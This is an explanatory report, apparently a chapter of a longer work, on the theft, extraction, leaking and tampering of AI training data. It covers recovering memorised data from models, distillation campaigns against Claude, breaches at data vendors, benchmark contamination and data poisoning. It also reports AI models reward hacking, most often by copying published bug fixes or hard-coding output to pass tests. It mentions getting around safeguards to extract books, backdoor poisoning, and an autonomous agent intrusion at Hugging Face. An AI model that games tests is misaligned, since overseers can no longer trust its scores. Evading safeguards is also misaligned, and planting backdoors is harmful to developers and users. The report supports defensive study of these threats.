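A model has memorised a passage if training encoded that particular passage in its weights. Extraction means prompting the model to reproduce it. *Extracting books from production language models* (Ahmed, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) describes the usual test, in which researchers take 100 tokens of known training text, give the model the first 50 and check whether it continues with exactly the other 50.

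No model can memorise all its pretraining data, because the weights are far too small. The 13-billion-weight version of OLMo 2 takes up about 26 gigabytes at two bytes per weight, while its pretraining mix is more than 800 times as large. Its fine-tuning examples, however, contain only about 1.3 billion tokens, or roughly 5 gigabytes. *Approximating Language Model Training Data from Weights* (Morris, Yin and colleagues, 2025) notes that models in general can easily memorise a small fine-tuning dataset even if they lack room for the pretraining corpus.

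Ahmed and colleagues tested four commercial models in August and September 2025 by giving each one the opening of a book and asking it to continue. For two of the models, they first had to get around safeguards. They recovered 95.8% of the first Harry Potter book from Claude 3.7 Sonnet, 76.8% from Gemini 2.5 Pro, 70.3% from Grok 3 and 4.0% from GPT-4.1, counting only long passages that were nearly word for word. These results are not typical. Most of the team's experiments recovered 10% or less, even though they chose the eleven copyrighted books mainly because an open model had memorised them heavily. The settings also differed between models, so the figures can't be used to rank them.

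A rival gains almost nothing from this, since it can buy the book. The experiment also required a copy of the book, to supply the opening lines and to check the output. A rival looking for an unpublished archive would have no such copy, and could not easily tell a real passage from a plausible invention. The results matter more for copyright, and they show that a closed model's safeguards do not reliably stop it from outputting memorised text.

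### Recovering fine-tuning data from an open model

For someone who wants to train a model, a close paraphrase of a training example is about as useful as the original. Barbero and colleagues therefore looked for matches in meaning. They generated one million samples from OLMo 2 13B, whose training data is public, and searched its fine-tuning examples for the closest match to each. To compare texts, they used an embedding model, which turns texts with similar meanings into similar lists of numbers. They scored the similarity of each pair of lists, with a maximum of 1, and counted a score of 0.95 or more as memorised.

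The older approach compares spelling:

similarity = 1 − (edits needed to turn one text into the other) / (length of the longer text)

The usual threshold for a match by spelling is 0.9. One generated sample repeated a training question about 12³ × 6⁴ ÷ 432, along with its worked solution, but changed some of the wrong answer options. It scored 0.70 for spelling and 0.986 for meaning. The team conservatively estimates that matching by spelling undercounts the recoverable data at least tenfold because it misses cases like this. The team chose the 0.95 threshold for meaning by judgement, after reading samples at different scores. The model was more likely to reproduce an example if similar ones had appeared earlier in its training, or if the fine-tuning data contained several versions of it.

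Barbero and colleagues then tested whether such samples are useful. They collected about 930,000, filtered them with Gemini 2.5 and used them to fine-tune the smaller OLMo 2 model, which has 7 billion weights. The table compares the resulting model with one the team fine-tuned on the original data.

| Test | Original data (%) | Recovered data (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Varied reasoning (BBH) | 49.4 | 51.6 |
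| Exam questions (MMLU) | 61.2 | 60.5 |
| Competition mathematics (MATH) | 20.8 | 17.1 |
| School mathematics (GSM8K) | 73.8 | 78.5 |
| Factual recall (PopQA) | 25.3 | 24.9 |
| Truthfulness (TruthfulQA) | 51.1 | 55.3 |
| Following instructions (IFEval) | 66.2 | 50.3 |
| Reading comprehension (DROP) | 59.5 | 59.2 |
| Average | 50.9 | 49.7 |

The recovered data did nearly as well on average, even though it contained only about 850 million tokens. The one large drop was in following precise instructions, and the team suspects that its samples included too few examples of that skill. The comparison leaves out the model's scores before fine-tuning, so it does not show how much of the improvement the recovered data reproduced. The team also did not separate near-copies from new examples in a similar style, so some of the benefit may come from the new ones, though the difference would not matter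 to a rival.

### Recovering questions for reinforcement learning

Barbero and colleagues were more surprised to find that models also recite questions from reinforcement learning, which rewards successful attempts instead of directly raising the probability of the text in each example, as fine-tuning does. A model called Open-Reasoner-Zero produced some of its training questions word for word. For reasons the team does not know, the probability that the model would write certain questions rose from about 10⁻¹¹ before reinforcement learning to 10⁻⁵ after it.

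The recovered questions were good enough to train another model. The team trained Qwen 2.5 7B on a public set of 57,000 mathematics questions and generated 100,000 samples from the trained model. It used Gemini 2.5 to discard incomplete or incorrect samples, then picked 57,000 of the rest at random. A fresh copy of Qwen trained on these had scores comparable to the first model's on four mathematics tests. Mathematics is a favourable case because a simple grader needs only a question and its final answer.

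Barbero and colleagues limit their findings to open-weight models. They think a similar attack on a closed model would be harder, though not necessarily impossible. They could check their results only on models with public training data, and the ones they used were small.

### Inferring the data from a change in the weights

Morris and colleagues work from the weights directly. Many developers publish both a base model and a fine-tuned version of it, and the difference between the two sets of weights reflects the fine-tuning data. The team searches a large public collection for texts that would have changed the base model in a similar way.

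Suppose a model had only two weights, and fine-tuning changed them by (+2, +1). If one training step on a candidate text would change them by (+0.2, +0.1), the text scores 0.2 × 2 + 0.1 × 1 = 0.5. A text that would change them by (−0.1, +0.2) scores 0. The method chooses a set of texts whose combined effect scores highly, rather than the texts with the highest individual scores, which tend to resemble one another and make a poor training set.

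The team tested this on GPT-2 medium, a small model from 2019, after fine-tuning it on 10,000 examples from each of several classification tasks. For each task, the team then chose 1,000 Wikipedia passages, had the fine-tuned model label them and trained a new model on the labeled passages. The table shows the new model's accuracy.

| Task | Random passages (%) | Chosen passages (%) | True data (%) |
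|---|---|---|---|
| News articles, 4 topics | 65.6 | 80.1 | 88.3 |
| Encyclopedia entries, 14 topics | 40.2 | 59.9 | 88.0 |
| Film reviews, good or bad | 55.2 | 63.8 | 80.9 |

The method also worked for ordinary text. It reduced the perplexity of a Llama model with 3 billion weights from 3.3 to 2.3, compared with 2.0 using the true data. Perplexity measures how poorly a model predicts the next token.

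These texts are substitutes for the training data, not copies of it. In the Llama test, a model trained on the chosen texts did better than one trained on random texts, though by the team's measures the chosen texts were hardly closer to the true data. If the public collection contains the real examples, the method can help find them, so a rival might use it to learn which public dataset a developer chose. The method needs the weights from before and after fine-tuning, so a thief who took only the finished version of a closed model could not use it.

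### Asking a competitor's model

Developers often train a smaller model on the answers of a larger one, which is called distillation. Barbero and colleagues point out that if the larger model repeats some of its training data, the smaller one is partly training on that data too. Even if the larger model repeats none of it, a rival can ask new questions, train on the answers, and benefit from skills that the owner paid experts to teach the model.

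*Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (Anthropic, February 2026) reports that three Chinese companies distilled Claude through more than 16 million exchanges, using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. It attributes over 13 million of the exchanges to MiniMax, over 3.4 million to Moonshot and over 150,000 to DeepSeek. MiniMax and Moonshot mostly sought Claude's skills in coding and using tools. DeepSeek also had Claude grade answers against rubrics, which made Claude serve as a reward model for reinforcement learning. DeepSeek could therefore benefit from Anthropic's investment in human judgements without seeing the judgements themselves. Anthropic adds that distillers sometimes generate tens of thousands of tasks for reinforcement learning instead of collecting answers.

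The cost of such a campaign depends mainly on the length of the answers, which Anthropic does not give. At 2,000 tokens per answer and $15 per million tokens, the price Erdil and colleagues used for a different model, each exchange would cost 3 cents. DeepSeek's 150,000 exchanges would cost $4,500 and MiniMax's 13 million would cost $390,000. Long coding sessions would cost many times more. For comparison, 150,000 human judgements at $1 each would cost $150,000. Other AI judges are also cheap, so DeepSeek would have saved little money by choosing Claude over one of them and may have wanted a better judge.

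None of the three companies had replied by the time the technology news site TechInformed reported on the accusations. Erik Cambria, a professor of AI in Singapore, said the line between legitimate use and exploitation is often blurry, since American developers use distillation too. Austin Horng-En Wang, a political scientist at RAND, suggested that Anthropic might be trying to strengthen the case against selling chips to Chinese companies. Anthropic did argue for export controls in the same post. But that month OpenAI also accused DeepSeek of similar conduct, and Google reported a campaign that used more than 100,000 prompts to try to extract the reasoning of its Gemini model.

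### Later accusations and replies

In June, Anthropic told US senators that Alibaba's Qwen laboratory had used 25,000 fake accounts for nearly 29 million exchanges with Claude since April (Constantin, 2026, *Anthropic accuses Alibaba of running largest distillation campaign against Claude*). Alibaba did not respond to the Chinese state newspaper Global Times. The newspaper quoted Tian Feng, formerly of a research institute at the Chinese company SenseTime, who called distillation a common technique and the accusation an attempt to hold China back (Chen and Zhang, 2026, *Anthropic's 'distillation' claims against Chinese firm lack substance*).

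The dispute reached the White House in July, when Michael Kratsios, a technology official in the Trump administration, accused Moonshot of distilling Claude Fable 5 (Chow, 2026, *Trump tech official accuses China's Moonshot AI of stealing from Anthropic*). China rejected the claim and insisted that its AI industry had progressed independently (The News International, 2026, *Why China is rejecting US claims that Moonshot AI stole Anthropic technology*). Several researchers objected that there was no evidence, and some pointed to technical innovations in Moonshot's Kimi K3 model (Shen, 2026, *AI experts blast US claims of 'IP theft' by Moonshot's Kimi K3*).

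Anthropic published more detail in September. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) accuses seven Chinese companies and gives minimum figures for five of them:

| Company | Exchanges | Period in 2026 | Average per day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | 151 million | May to July | 1.6 million |
| Moonshot | 23 million | May to July | 250,000 |
| DeepSeek | 12.1 million | 14 days in July | 860,000 |
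| Zhipu (Z.ai) | 3.4 million | 17 days in June and July | 200,000 |
| Xiaomi | 400,000 | 20 days in March and April | 20,000 |

The other two are MiniMax and SenseTime, Tian's former employer. These figures don't measure how much training data each company obtained. Zhipu, for example, used most of its exchanges to clean up material it had already collected. Some companies also used Claude to help build their own data. According to Anthropic, Zhipu had Claude judge answers, filter training data and write tasks with solutions and tests, while Alibaba had it help develop RL environments. The account of Moonshot mentions Anthropic's Opus models but not Fable 5, so it adds little support for Kratsios's specific accusation.

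The same month, three American security agencies, the NSA, CISA and FBI, issued a joint advisory, *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* (2026). It names six companies, describes distillation as the core of their development strategy and states, without giving figures, that distillation made development much faster and cheaper. It also calls DeepSeek's published training cost for V3 misleading because the figure excludes the cost of data from distillation. Parts of the advisory are careless. For example, it lists GPT-5 among the models that DeepSeek distilled to train R1 and V3, but OpenAI released GPT-5 months after R1.

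It is still unclear how much the accused companies gained. Anthropic reports that in its own research, distillation produced significant improvements with fewer exchanges than these campaigns collected, but it gives no measurements. *China's Adversarial AI Distillation of US Frontier Models*, an October report by the American think tank SCSP, cautions that the counts are allegations by the provider and that a narrowing gap between American and Chinese models does not prove distillation caused it. On an index of more than 50 benchmarks, the gap between the best American and Chinese models shrank from about 26 points in September 2023 to about 3 in January 2025, then grew to about 9 by November 2025. Most of the narrowing therefore happened at least a year before Anthropic first reported these campaigns, although the three agencies say DeepSeek's distillation began in late 2024.

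### How much data do stolen weights carry?

The experiments on open models suggest that anyone who has a model's weights can recover a rough version of its post-training data. A thief who has the weights may therefore have little reason to steal the fine-tuning examples as well. For the same reason, keeping those examples secret protects a developer less if it publishes the weights.

A thief cannot extract hidden tests this way, because a model can memorise only what it reads during training. In the calendar task, a thief might get the model to reproduce the instruction and write a repair, but would have to write new tests. Even in the mathematics experiment, the model presumably supplied answers by solving the questions, because reinforcement learning normally gives the answers only to the grader.

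A main model trained directly on preference data could memorise some of the answer pairs. If the developer trains only a reward model on the pairs, a rival can't simply prompt that model to recite them, because it produces no text.

Personal records extracted from a model must be more accurate than training examples to be useful. A mathematics question is still good if its wrong options have changed, but a phone number with one wrong digit is useless to anyone looking for the person. A record that appears only once in the training data is also less likely to be extracted than one that appears many times, and an outsider may be unable to tell whether it is real. The weights are therefore a poor substitute for a stolen file of customer records. But a single accurate record can still harm the person it describes, even if it has no value for training, and privacy law may treat a model that has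 memorised it differently from one that has not.

### When is asking cheaper than stealing?

The formula for a thief's gain compares theft with the cheapest lawful substitute. But a company willing to break into a competitor's network would presumably also be willing to break its terms of use, so the option of distilling the competitor's model can lower the gain further. In the first example, a rival that stole comparisons gained $2.9 million. Suppose it could instead get equally good judgements by spending $200,000 and half a month querying a competitor's model. Theft would then save only that money and time, and the gain would fall to 0.5 × 0.8 × ($0.2 million + $0.5 million) + $0.5 million, or $780,000.

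Querying also lets a rival keep its data current by switching to each new model on release, whereas a stolen batch of preference data becomes outdated. According to Anthropic, when it released a new model during MiniMax's distillation campaign, MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to that model within 24 hours.

However, a rival can't get everything this way. It can have a competitor's model write new tests for the calendar program, as Zhipu reportedly did for other tasks, and these may be good enough for training. But the rival won't learn from them which behaviour the owner rewards or what product it is planning. The competitor's model also has to be good at the work. On tasks as hard as Halluminate's company acquisitions, a rival would still need experts to find the mistakes in the answers it collected. It also can't get a hospital's actual records or a newspaper's complete archive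 by questioning a model.

Conversations with users are an exception, because a rival can sometimes buy them. Anthropic reports that SenseTime bought transcripts of users' conversations with Claude from intermediaries that had logged them. It also accuses DeepSeek, Moonshot and Xiaomi of feeding their own users' conversations into Claude to generate training data. Some of these conversations contained names, email addresses and company information. Users' information could therefore leak without a break-in.

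Developers can also make querying harder. Anthropic now shows users only a summary of Claude's reasoning, which makes transcripts less useful for training, and requires some users to verify their identity. The three agencies recommend subtly altering the answers given to suspected distillers. According to Anthropic, Zhipu gave up trying to obtain cybersecurity skills from Fable 5 and turned to models with weaker safeguards. Anthropic has seen no attempts against Mythos 5, which the public cannot use. If these defences work, stealing the underlying data will become more attractive.

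## Where have these assets leaked?

The best-documented leaks of training material began at companies that work for AI developers, not at the developers themselves. A data vendor may hold instructions and judgements for several competing developers and depends on its own suppliers. In 2026 attackers exploited such connections at Mercor, the vendor that recruits lawyers, doctors and engineers, and at Fireworks AI, a company that runs open-weight models for others.

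### How attackers reached Mercor

The Mercor breach started with LiteLLM, a free software library that connects programs to AI services. According to The Next Web's *Meta freezes AI data work after breach puts training secrets at risk* (2026), a group called TeamPCP first attacked Trivy, a widely used security scanner. That attack gave the group a LiteLLM maintainer's credentials, which it used to publish two malicious versions of the library.

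*Security Townhall Updates* (Dholakia and Jaff, 2026) dates the first version to 10:39 UTC on 24 March and reports that both versions were online for about 40 minutes. The Next Web gives the date as 27 March, but Dholakia and Jaff are probably right because they run the project. People download LiteLLM about 97 million times a month, or roughly 90,000 times every 40 minutes, though many of the downloads in that window would have been of older, safe versions. LiteLLM's *Security Update* (2026) announced a clean release on 30 March.

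One poisoned version ran its hidden code whenever a program loaded the library, and the other ran it whenever any Python program started. Both collected cloud keys, database passwords and similar credentials and sent them to the attackers' server. The code did not have to find any training data itself, because anyone who received the credentials could log in later and copy whatever data they gave access to.

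### What the attackers claimed and what Mercor confirmed

At the end of March, a gang using the name Lapsus$ claimed to have taken about four terabytes of data from Mercor. According to SANS Internet Storm Center (2026), Mercor then became the first organisation to acknowledge publicly that TeamPCP's campaign had harmed it. Mercor confirmed that it was "one of thousands of companies" affected by the LiteLLM attack and had outside experts investigating. It did not answer questions about the gang's claims for Nolan's (2026) article, *Mercor, a $10 billion AI startup that works with companies including OpenAI*. It is unclear how the gang got the data, although security researchers believe the gang and TeamPCP work together.

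The size of the theft is therefore only a claim, and accounts of it differ. Smalley's *Mercor confirms security incident tied to LiteLLM supply chain attack* puts it at hundreds of gigabytes. The Next Web took the fullest list from court filings and the hackers' statements: 939 gigabytes of source code, a 211-gigabyte user database and about three terabytes of recorded interviews and identity documents. The gang also published samples that appeared to include Slack messages, internal support tickets and two videos of contractors talking to Mercor's AI systems. The samples suggest that the gang had some of Mercor's files but do not confirm the rest of the list.

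None of the large items on the list is a customer's training data, but this is only slightly reassuring because the most useful files would be too small to stand out. A million preference comparisons would make up about 0.25% of the claimed total, and a guide for raters could be attached to a single Slack message. Nolan said that reports of the breach exposing customers' datasets and secret projects were unconfirmed.

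### Meta's pause and its aftermath

By early April, Meta had indefinitely suspended its work with Mercor. WIRED, which first reported the suspension, said it was unclear whether the exposed data would help a competitor. OpenAI investigated whether the breach had exposed its training data, but kept its Mercor projects running and said the incident did not affect its users' data. Anthropic made no public comment, though some reports included it among the companies reviewing their exposure.

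The pause also revealed a little about Meta's plans. GRC Report's *Meta Hits Pause on Mercor as Breach Sends a Chill* described a project in which contractors were helping Meta's models verify information across several sources. Staff on the project learned only that Meta was reassessing its scope. Contractors on Meta's projects could no longer log hours, so the people who produced the data were probably the first to lose money.

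On 1 April, Lisa Gill of Hawaii filed a class action against Mercor in a federal court in California, alleging that weak security exposed more than 40,000 people to identity theft and fraud. The files may include the names and Social Security numbers of current and former contractors. Those records could be the most expensive part of the breach for Mercor.

*Mercor eyes a $20bn valuation and buys Deeptune* (Dina, July 2026) reports that Mercor lost Meta as a customer, but still lists OpenAI, Anthropic and Google as customers. Mercor was then discussing an investment that would value it at $20 billion, twice its valuation in October 2025. Investors and most of its largest customers evidently did not regard the breach as disastrous. But this is weak evidence about what rivals learned, because an AI developer may stay with a vendor that leaked its instructions if switching would delay the developer's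 next model.

### What customers feared at Scale AI

Developers had already faced a similar worry in 2025, about a vendor that had not been hacked. In June, Meta agreed to pay $14.3 billion for 49% of Scale AI, one of the largest data vendors, and hired its chief executive, Alexandr Wang. Within days, Reuters reported that Google planned to stop working with Scale, citing people familiar with the matter. Google had expected to pay Scale about $200 million that year. OpenAI confirmed that it was winding down its work with Scale, a process it had started before the deal.

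Customers had given Scale proprietary data and early versions of products for its workers to assess, and they feared that Meta could learn their research priorities through its stake in Scale. Scale said it was committed to protecting customers' data, but Google looked for other vendors without proof that anything had reached Meta. To protect its secrets, Google only had to switch vendors and could spend the same $200 million elsewhere, so that sum does not measure what the secrets were worth.

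Later that month, Business Insider reported that Scale, a vendor, had kept project instructions in Google Docs that anyone with the link could open. Its reporters read thousands of pages in 85 of these documents. Some were manuals that Google had marked confidential, with advice on fixing weaknesses in its chatbot, then called Bard. The documents also covered work for Meta and included 700 prompts for an xAI project on conversational skills. Some spreadsheets listed workers' names and private email addresses. Scale began an investigation and turned off public sharing.

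A competitor with those links would not have needed to break into anything to learn what Google was trying to fix. Such manuals would be worth more as information about plans (the term I in the formula) than as training data. Even if an expert spent half an hour on each of the 700 prompts at $100 an hour, replacing them would cost only $35,000.

Moving to another vendor does not remove the risk. Mercor's annualised revenue grew from $100 million to $500 million in the six months to September 2025, a period in which customers were leaving Scale. Some developers may have left Scale over confidentiality and then given similar material to Mercor, which was breached the following spring.

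### Fireworks AI and Cursor's traces

On 6 October 2026, Fireworks discovered that someone was misusing its internal credentials. It first reported that the intruder had taken keys and passwords that customers had stored for evaluation jobs, and that it had no evidence of access to datasets or training data. On 9 November it disclosed that the intruder had also reached datasets and incomplete model weights in a limited number of accounts (David, 2026, *Fireworks AI Breach*). *AI company Fireworks says hackers stole data, billing info during October breaches* (Greig, 2026) describes a second intrusion on 24 October, through a cloud provider that hosted Fireworks' development machines.

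One of the affected customers was Cursor, which makes an AI code editor. According to Cursor's *An update on our recent security incident*, published on 13 November, Cursor had given Fireworks a key to a shared storage area. Fireworks exposed the key, and an attacker used it to copy traces of Cursor's coding agent at work. Most of the traces dated from 2025, and all came from sessions in which users had not turned on Privacy Mode, so Cursor had permission to train on them. The theft affected fewer than 0.05% of users.

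A few of the traces contained credentials that Cursor had failed to remove, and these let the attacker go further:

1. The attacker used them to enter some of the online tools that Cursor's staff use.
2. There the attacker found archived source code, customer support emails, summaries of some users' conversations with the coding agent, and more credentials.
3. On 29 October, the attacker used one of the stolen credentials to replace copies of Anthropic's Claude Code extension in Cursor's marketplace with malicious ones.
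4. Up to 5,000 users may have received the malicious extension in the 11 hours before Cursor removed it.

The key gave Fireworks read-only access to the storage area, so the attacker could have used it to copy everything there but not to plant false training examples.

A rival might have wanted the traces for fine-tuning, especially any that recorded work on private code, though their age would lower their value because agents had improved a great deal by late 2026. The attacker apparently had other uses for them. Fireworks attributes the intrusions to a financially motivated group that sells stolen access to language models, and the only use Cursor describes is searching for credentials. For such a thief, r in the formula is close to zero, yet the theft still caused considerable damage. The formula counts only an asset's value for developing models, not this kind of gain.

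The note-taking company Notion also had data at Fireworks. According to Notion's *Fireworks AI incident* (2026), Fireworks told the company on 2 November about the theft of a small dataset, which turned out to be synthetic test data. Notion disconnected its systems the next day and deleted its data from Fireworks the day after, though deletion could protect it only against later thefts. On 6 November, Fireworks warned that the attackers might also have reached customers' data, and two days later Notion found transcripts of users' AI chats among the affected files. Fewer than 1% of its workspaces were involved, and most of the transcripts had no label showing who wrote them.

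Speed also matters in the first days. According to David's timeline, Fireworks found the problem on 6 October, and the next day someone used compromised credentials to reach data belonging to the taxi company Uber, including drivers' licence information. Uber received its warning on 9 October. David notes that no public statement confirms that the Uber, Cursor and Notion incidents came from a single intrusion.

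Datasets can also leak from a company's own systems. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reports a July intrusion that an autonomous AI agent system carried out from start to finish. The company, which hosts public models and datasets, found that the intruder had accessed several credentials and a limited set of internal datasets, but found no evidence of tampering with the public ones.

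### Employees who change jobs

Employees can take confidential material using the access their jobs give them. In September 2025, Scale AI sued Mercor and Eugene Ling, a former employee whom Mercor had hired. Scale alleged that Ling had taken more than 100 confidential documents about its customers and strategy and had tried to win one of its largest customers for Mercor. Mercor replied that Ling had old files in a personal Google Drive, but that Mercor had never opened them and had offered to have Ling destroy them.

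The documents in that dispute seem to concern the business of selling data more than the data itself, but they could still be valuable. A list of what each developer is buying would help a competing vendor bid for contracts, and any developer who saw it would learn what the others were working on.

xAI's dispute with OpenAI is closer to the theft of training methods. In August 2025, xAI sued Xuechen Li, a former engineer, for allegedly copying confidential files about its Grok models before taking a job at OpenAI. The following month it sued OpenAI itself, alleging a wider effort to obtain its source code and other secrets by hiring its staff. In February 2026, a federal judge in California dismissed the complaint against OpenAI but allowed xAI to revise it. The judge found that xAI had not alleged facts showing that OpenAI encouraged its new employees to steal, or that they used stolen secrets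 once they worked there.

That ruling distinguishes between an employee copying files, the employee joining a competitor, and the competitor using the files. Evidence of the first two doesn't establish the third. A court must also decide whether the files are trade secrets, which depends partly on how carefully the owner protected them.

In January 2026, a jury convicted Linwei Ding, a former Google engineer, of economic espionage and theft of trade secrets. Ding had copied thousands of pages about Google's AI chips and the software that coordinates them in large clusters. These documents covered training infrastructure rather than datasets or graders, so they would have helped a rival that had data but could not train efficiently.

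### Routes, assets and harm

The table lists what each incident put at risk separately from any established harm. It marks where the only evidence is an allegation.

| Case | Route | Asset | Harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mercor, 2026 | Supplier's software, then the vendor | Workers' records and source code (claimed); customers' training data (unconfirmed) | Mercor lost Meta's business; identity theft risk alleged |
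| Scale AI documents, 2025 | Open documents at a vendor | Instructions, prompts, workers' details | Reporters read the files |
| Cursor, 2026 | Key held by a supplier | Agent traces | Copying confirmed; led to further intrusions and a malicious extension |
| Notion, 2026 | Supplier | Test data, users' chats | Exposure confirmed |
| Hugging Face, 2026 | Direct intrusion | Internal datasets | Access confirmed |
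| Scale AI v. Mercor, filed 2025 | Employee | Documents on customers and strategy | Alleged |
| xAI v. OpenAI, filed 2025 | Employees | Source code and other secrets | Alleged; complaint dismissed in February 2026 with leave to revise |
| Google engineer, convicted 2026 | Employee | Chip and cluster designs | Theft proved at trial |

No one has shown that a competitor trained a better model on the stolen material in any of these cases. The established harm is mainly lost business, the cost of the clean-up and the exposure of people who worked for a vendor or used a product. There may also have been competitive harm, since a rival that read the Scale manuals could have changed its plans without leaving any evidence of why.

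The table also lists mostly small assets. It includes no complete pretraining corpus and no confirmed theft of RL environments with their hidden tests. Size may partly explain the absence of a corpus, but the four terabytes that an attacker may have copied from Mercor would take only about nine hours to transfer at 1 gigabit per second. The absence of hidden tests is harder to explain, because they are small and pass through vendors as instructions do, but criminals may not recognise their value.

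### Thefts that never become public

Publicly known thefts are a biased sample, because the thieves with the most to gain from a dataset have the strongest reasons to keep quiet. An extortion gang has to announce what it took to get paid, and benefits from exaggerating, while a competitor or an intelligence service would lose by announcing anything.

If nine in ten extortion attempts became public but only one in twenty quiet thefts did, a public record of nine extortion attempts and one quiet theft would imply ten attempts and twenty thefts. Quiet theft would then be more common than extortion, despite appearing less often in the news. These rates are invented, and nobody knows the real ones, but even a moderate difference in detection could make the less common kind of case look more common.

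Disclosure rules add to the bias. Uber notified state attorneys general because the stolen files contained people's licence details. A company that lost only a scoring guide would usually have no such duty, and telling its competitors might make the damage worse. Incidents that involve personal information are therefore likely to be overrepresented. Incidents at vendors are likely to be overrepresented too, because one breach can lead several customers to publish notices, as happened with Fireworks. When an employee copies a folder at a developer, no notice appears unless the employer finds out and sues.

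According to the indictment, Ding began uploading files to a personal account in May 2022, after pasting their contents into a notes application and converting them to PDFs, which helped him avoid detection. Google discovered the uploads about 19 months later, in December 2023, when it searched his past network activity after learning that he had presented himself at an investor conference in Beijing as the head of a Chinese start-up.

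## Why must graders be hidden from the model, and data guarded against tampering?

A developer has to hide its graders from its own model as well as from rivals. A model that can find the tests or answers during training can earn a high score without learning to do the task. Tampering is a separate danger from theft, because someone who alters a grader or dataset can damage a model without copying either.

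### Scoring well without doing the task

Reward hacking means earning a high score in a way the task's designers did not intend. Suppose a hidden test checks whether the calendar program shows 29 February 2028. A model that has read the test could add a line to display that one date. The repair would pass the test, but the calendar would still skip 29 February 2032.

Even if the tests are hidden, a model can cheat by finding the solution. Many coding tasks reuse a real bug from a public project, and the container holds the project as it was before the fix. If the task's builder leaves the project's record of later changes in the container, the model can look up the fix. A researcher described this kind of cheating to Barber and Denain, along with searching for a published solution.

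In practice, models often look up the answers to coding tests. Cursor examined how Anthropic's Opus 4.8 Max behaved on such tests. In 57% of the attempts, the model found the fix on the public web and reproduced it almost word for word, and in 9% it searched the project's stored history for the later change that fixed the bug. The container in which a test runs can also contain less direct clues, such as a copy of the program newer than the buggy version, which was present in one task.

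These particular leaks are easy to close. Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* describes the institute's own runs of a popular coding test, in which it deletes all project history after the original bug report and gives the container no network access. Leaks are harder to close when a task requires web research. Models sometimes find ways around restrictions, so it is safer to keep tests out of the container than to rely on file permissions to hide them.

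Reward hacking wastes computation because the training software rewards a copied fix as much as one the model worked out. Suppose 16 of 64 attempts pass, 12 by copying the fix and 4 by working it out. All 16 get equal credit, so three quarters of the reinforcement goes to copying. More attempts will copy next time, and once all 64 do, the model can learn nothing more from the task. At about $2,400 of computation per task over five training runs, 500 tasks with leaked fixes could waste $1.2 million.

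The habit may also carry over to other work. A model that has practised looking for published fixes has had less practice at writing its own, and a customer's newly discovered bug has no published fix. A model that has learned to satisfy tests by displaying a single date might do the same with a customer's tests and so hide the fault. According to Barber and Denain, models have become better at avoiding reward hacking, but their interviewees still worried about it.

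### Answers that reach the open web

Contamination occurs when a test's questions or answers get into a model's training data. SWE-bench Verified, the test that Epoch AI runs, consists of 500 problems from 12 public programming projects, so ordinary web crawls collect many of the solutions. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes how the company had GPT-5 question three models, one each from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, over 15 turns per problem. All three reproduced the original fix or exact details of the wording for some problems. Google's model did this for one problem when given only its identification number. GPT-5 could see the answers and might have given them away, so OpenAI had another model check the strongest cases for such leaks.

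Contamination matters more when the tests are faulty. In 35.5% of the 138 problems that OpenAI audited, the tests accepted only one way of writing the solution, even if others were correct. In another 18.8%, they checked for features that the instruction didn't mention. A model that remembers the original fix can pass such tests, while a competent programmer who has never seen it may fail. GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems that OpenAI considered almost impossible. One of them required a setting that the instruction left out, and the model's reasoning shows that it remembered the setting from a later version of the software.

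If a thief posts a developer's hidden tests online, web crawlers may collect them for future training corpora, including the developer's own. The developer could then no longer trust scores on those tests, even if no rival ever used the stolen files.

Questions also pass from one dataset to another. *RLVR Datasets and Where to Find Them* (Huang, Liu and colleagues, 2026), by a team mainly at Peking University and Tencent, traces 1,450,827 problems in public reinforcement-learning datasets, and in the collections behind them, to 20 original sources. The team first looked for identical text, then used an embedding model to find close matches, which it checked by hand. Fewer than 1% of the problems remained untraced.

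The team then compared the datasets with 14 mathematics benchmarks and found 36,148 leaked problems, or about one for every 40 problems it had traced. Some datasets included whole benchmarks. Other leaked problems differed from the benchmark's version only in spacing or line breaks, but a simple filter can miss even those. In one pair, both problems were the same puzzle about a game on nine cells, but one version added a genie and asked for a number instead of a formula. The count covers only matches with a similarity of at least 90%, and the team saw many more at around 80%.

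Removing leaked benchmark problems from the training data did not lower scores in this study. Huang and colleagues removed them from two datasets and trained a model with 8 billion weights on what was left. Its average score on seven mathematics benchmarks rose from 24.4 to 26.1 with one dataset and from 29.4 to 29.6 with the other. A smaller model improved by about half a point with each. These differences are small and could be due to chance, and the models may already have seen some of the benchmark problems in pretraining. Still, the results suggest that contamination can make a score hard to interpret without raising it much.

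### Canary strings and private tests

A canary string is a long random sequence of characters that the makers of a test put in every file. Developers can search their training data for the string and discard any document that contains it. The string can also reveal a leak after training, because a model that can reproduce it must have trained on a file that contained it.

A canary string works only if developers filter for it and people who copy the questions copy the string too, and the test's makers control neither. The dataset builders that Huang and colleagues studied had filtered, rewritten and recombined earlier collections, and a string at the top of a file would probably not survive that. Canary strings help even less with a test like SWE-bench Verified, because the fixes also exist in the original projects, whose maintainers have no reason to add one. OpenAI recommends that developers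 filter strictly for canary strings and that test makers password-protect published files, but it gives no measurement of how well either works.

Somewhat better evidence supports choosing less exposed material. OpenAI questioned models in the same way about SWE-bench Pro, a newer test, and found fewer and milder cases of contamination. No model could reproduce an original fix in full. But SWE-bench Pro also has a public portion, so contamination could increase as copies spread.

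The strictest option is for experts to write new tests and never publish them. Experts privately wrote the tests for OpenAI's GDPval, which covers professional work and is graded by trained reviewers, and OpenAI describes this approach as resource-intensive. Private tests also become less private with use, because anyone who runs one on a competitor's online model sends the questions to that competitor. Secrecy also limits how many people can look for faults in the tests, since every reviewer must be trusted not to leak them, and an audit can need many reviewers. For its audit of SWE-bench Verified, OpenAI had at least six engineers review each problem.

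### Poisoned pretraining data

Data poisoning means adding or changing training data to make a model misbehave. The usual aim is a backdoor, which makes the model misbehave only when a particular trigger appears in its input. Since developers crawl the public web, an attacker may be able to poison a corpus just by publishing pages.

Researchers used to assume that an attacker would need to control a certain percentage of the training corpus to poison a model. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), from Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute, the Alan Turing Institute and other institutions, tested this in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*. They trained models with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion weights, giving the larger ones proportionally more text, and added 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents to each corpus. They trained 72 models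 in total, with three runs of each combination and some extra corpus sizes for the smaller models.
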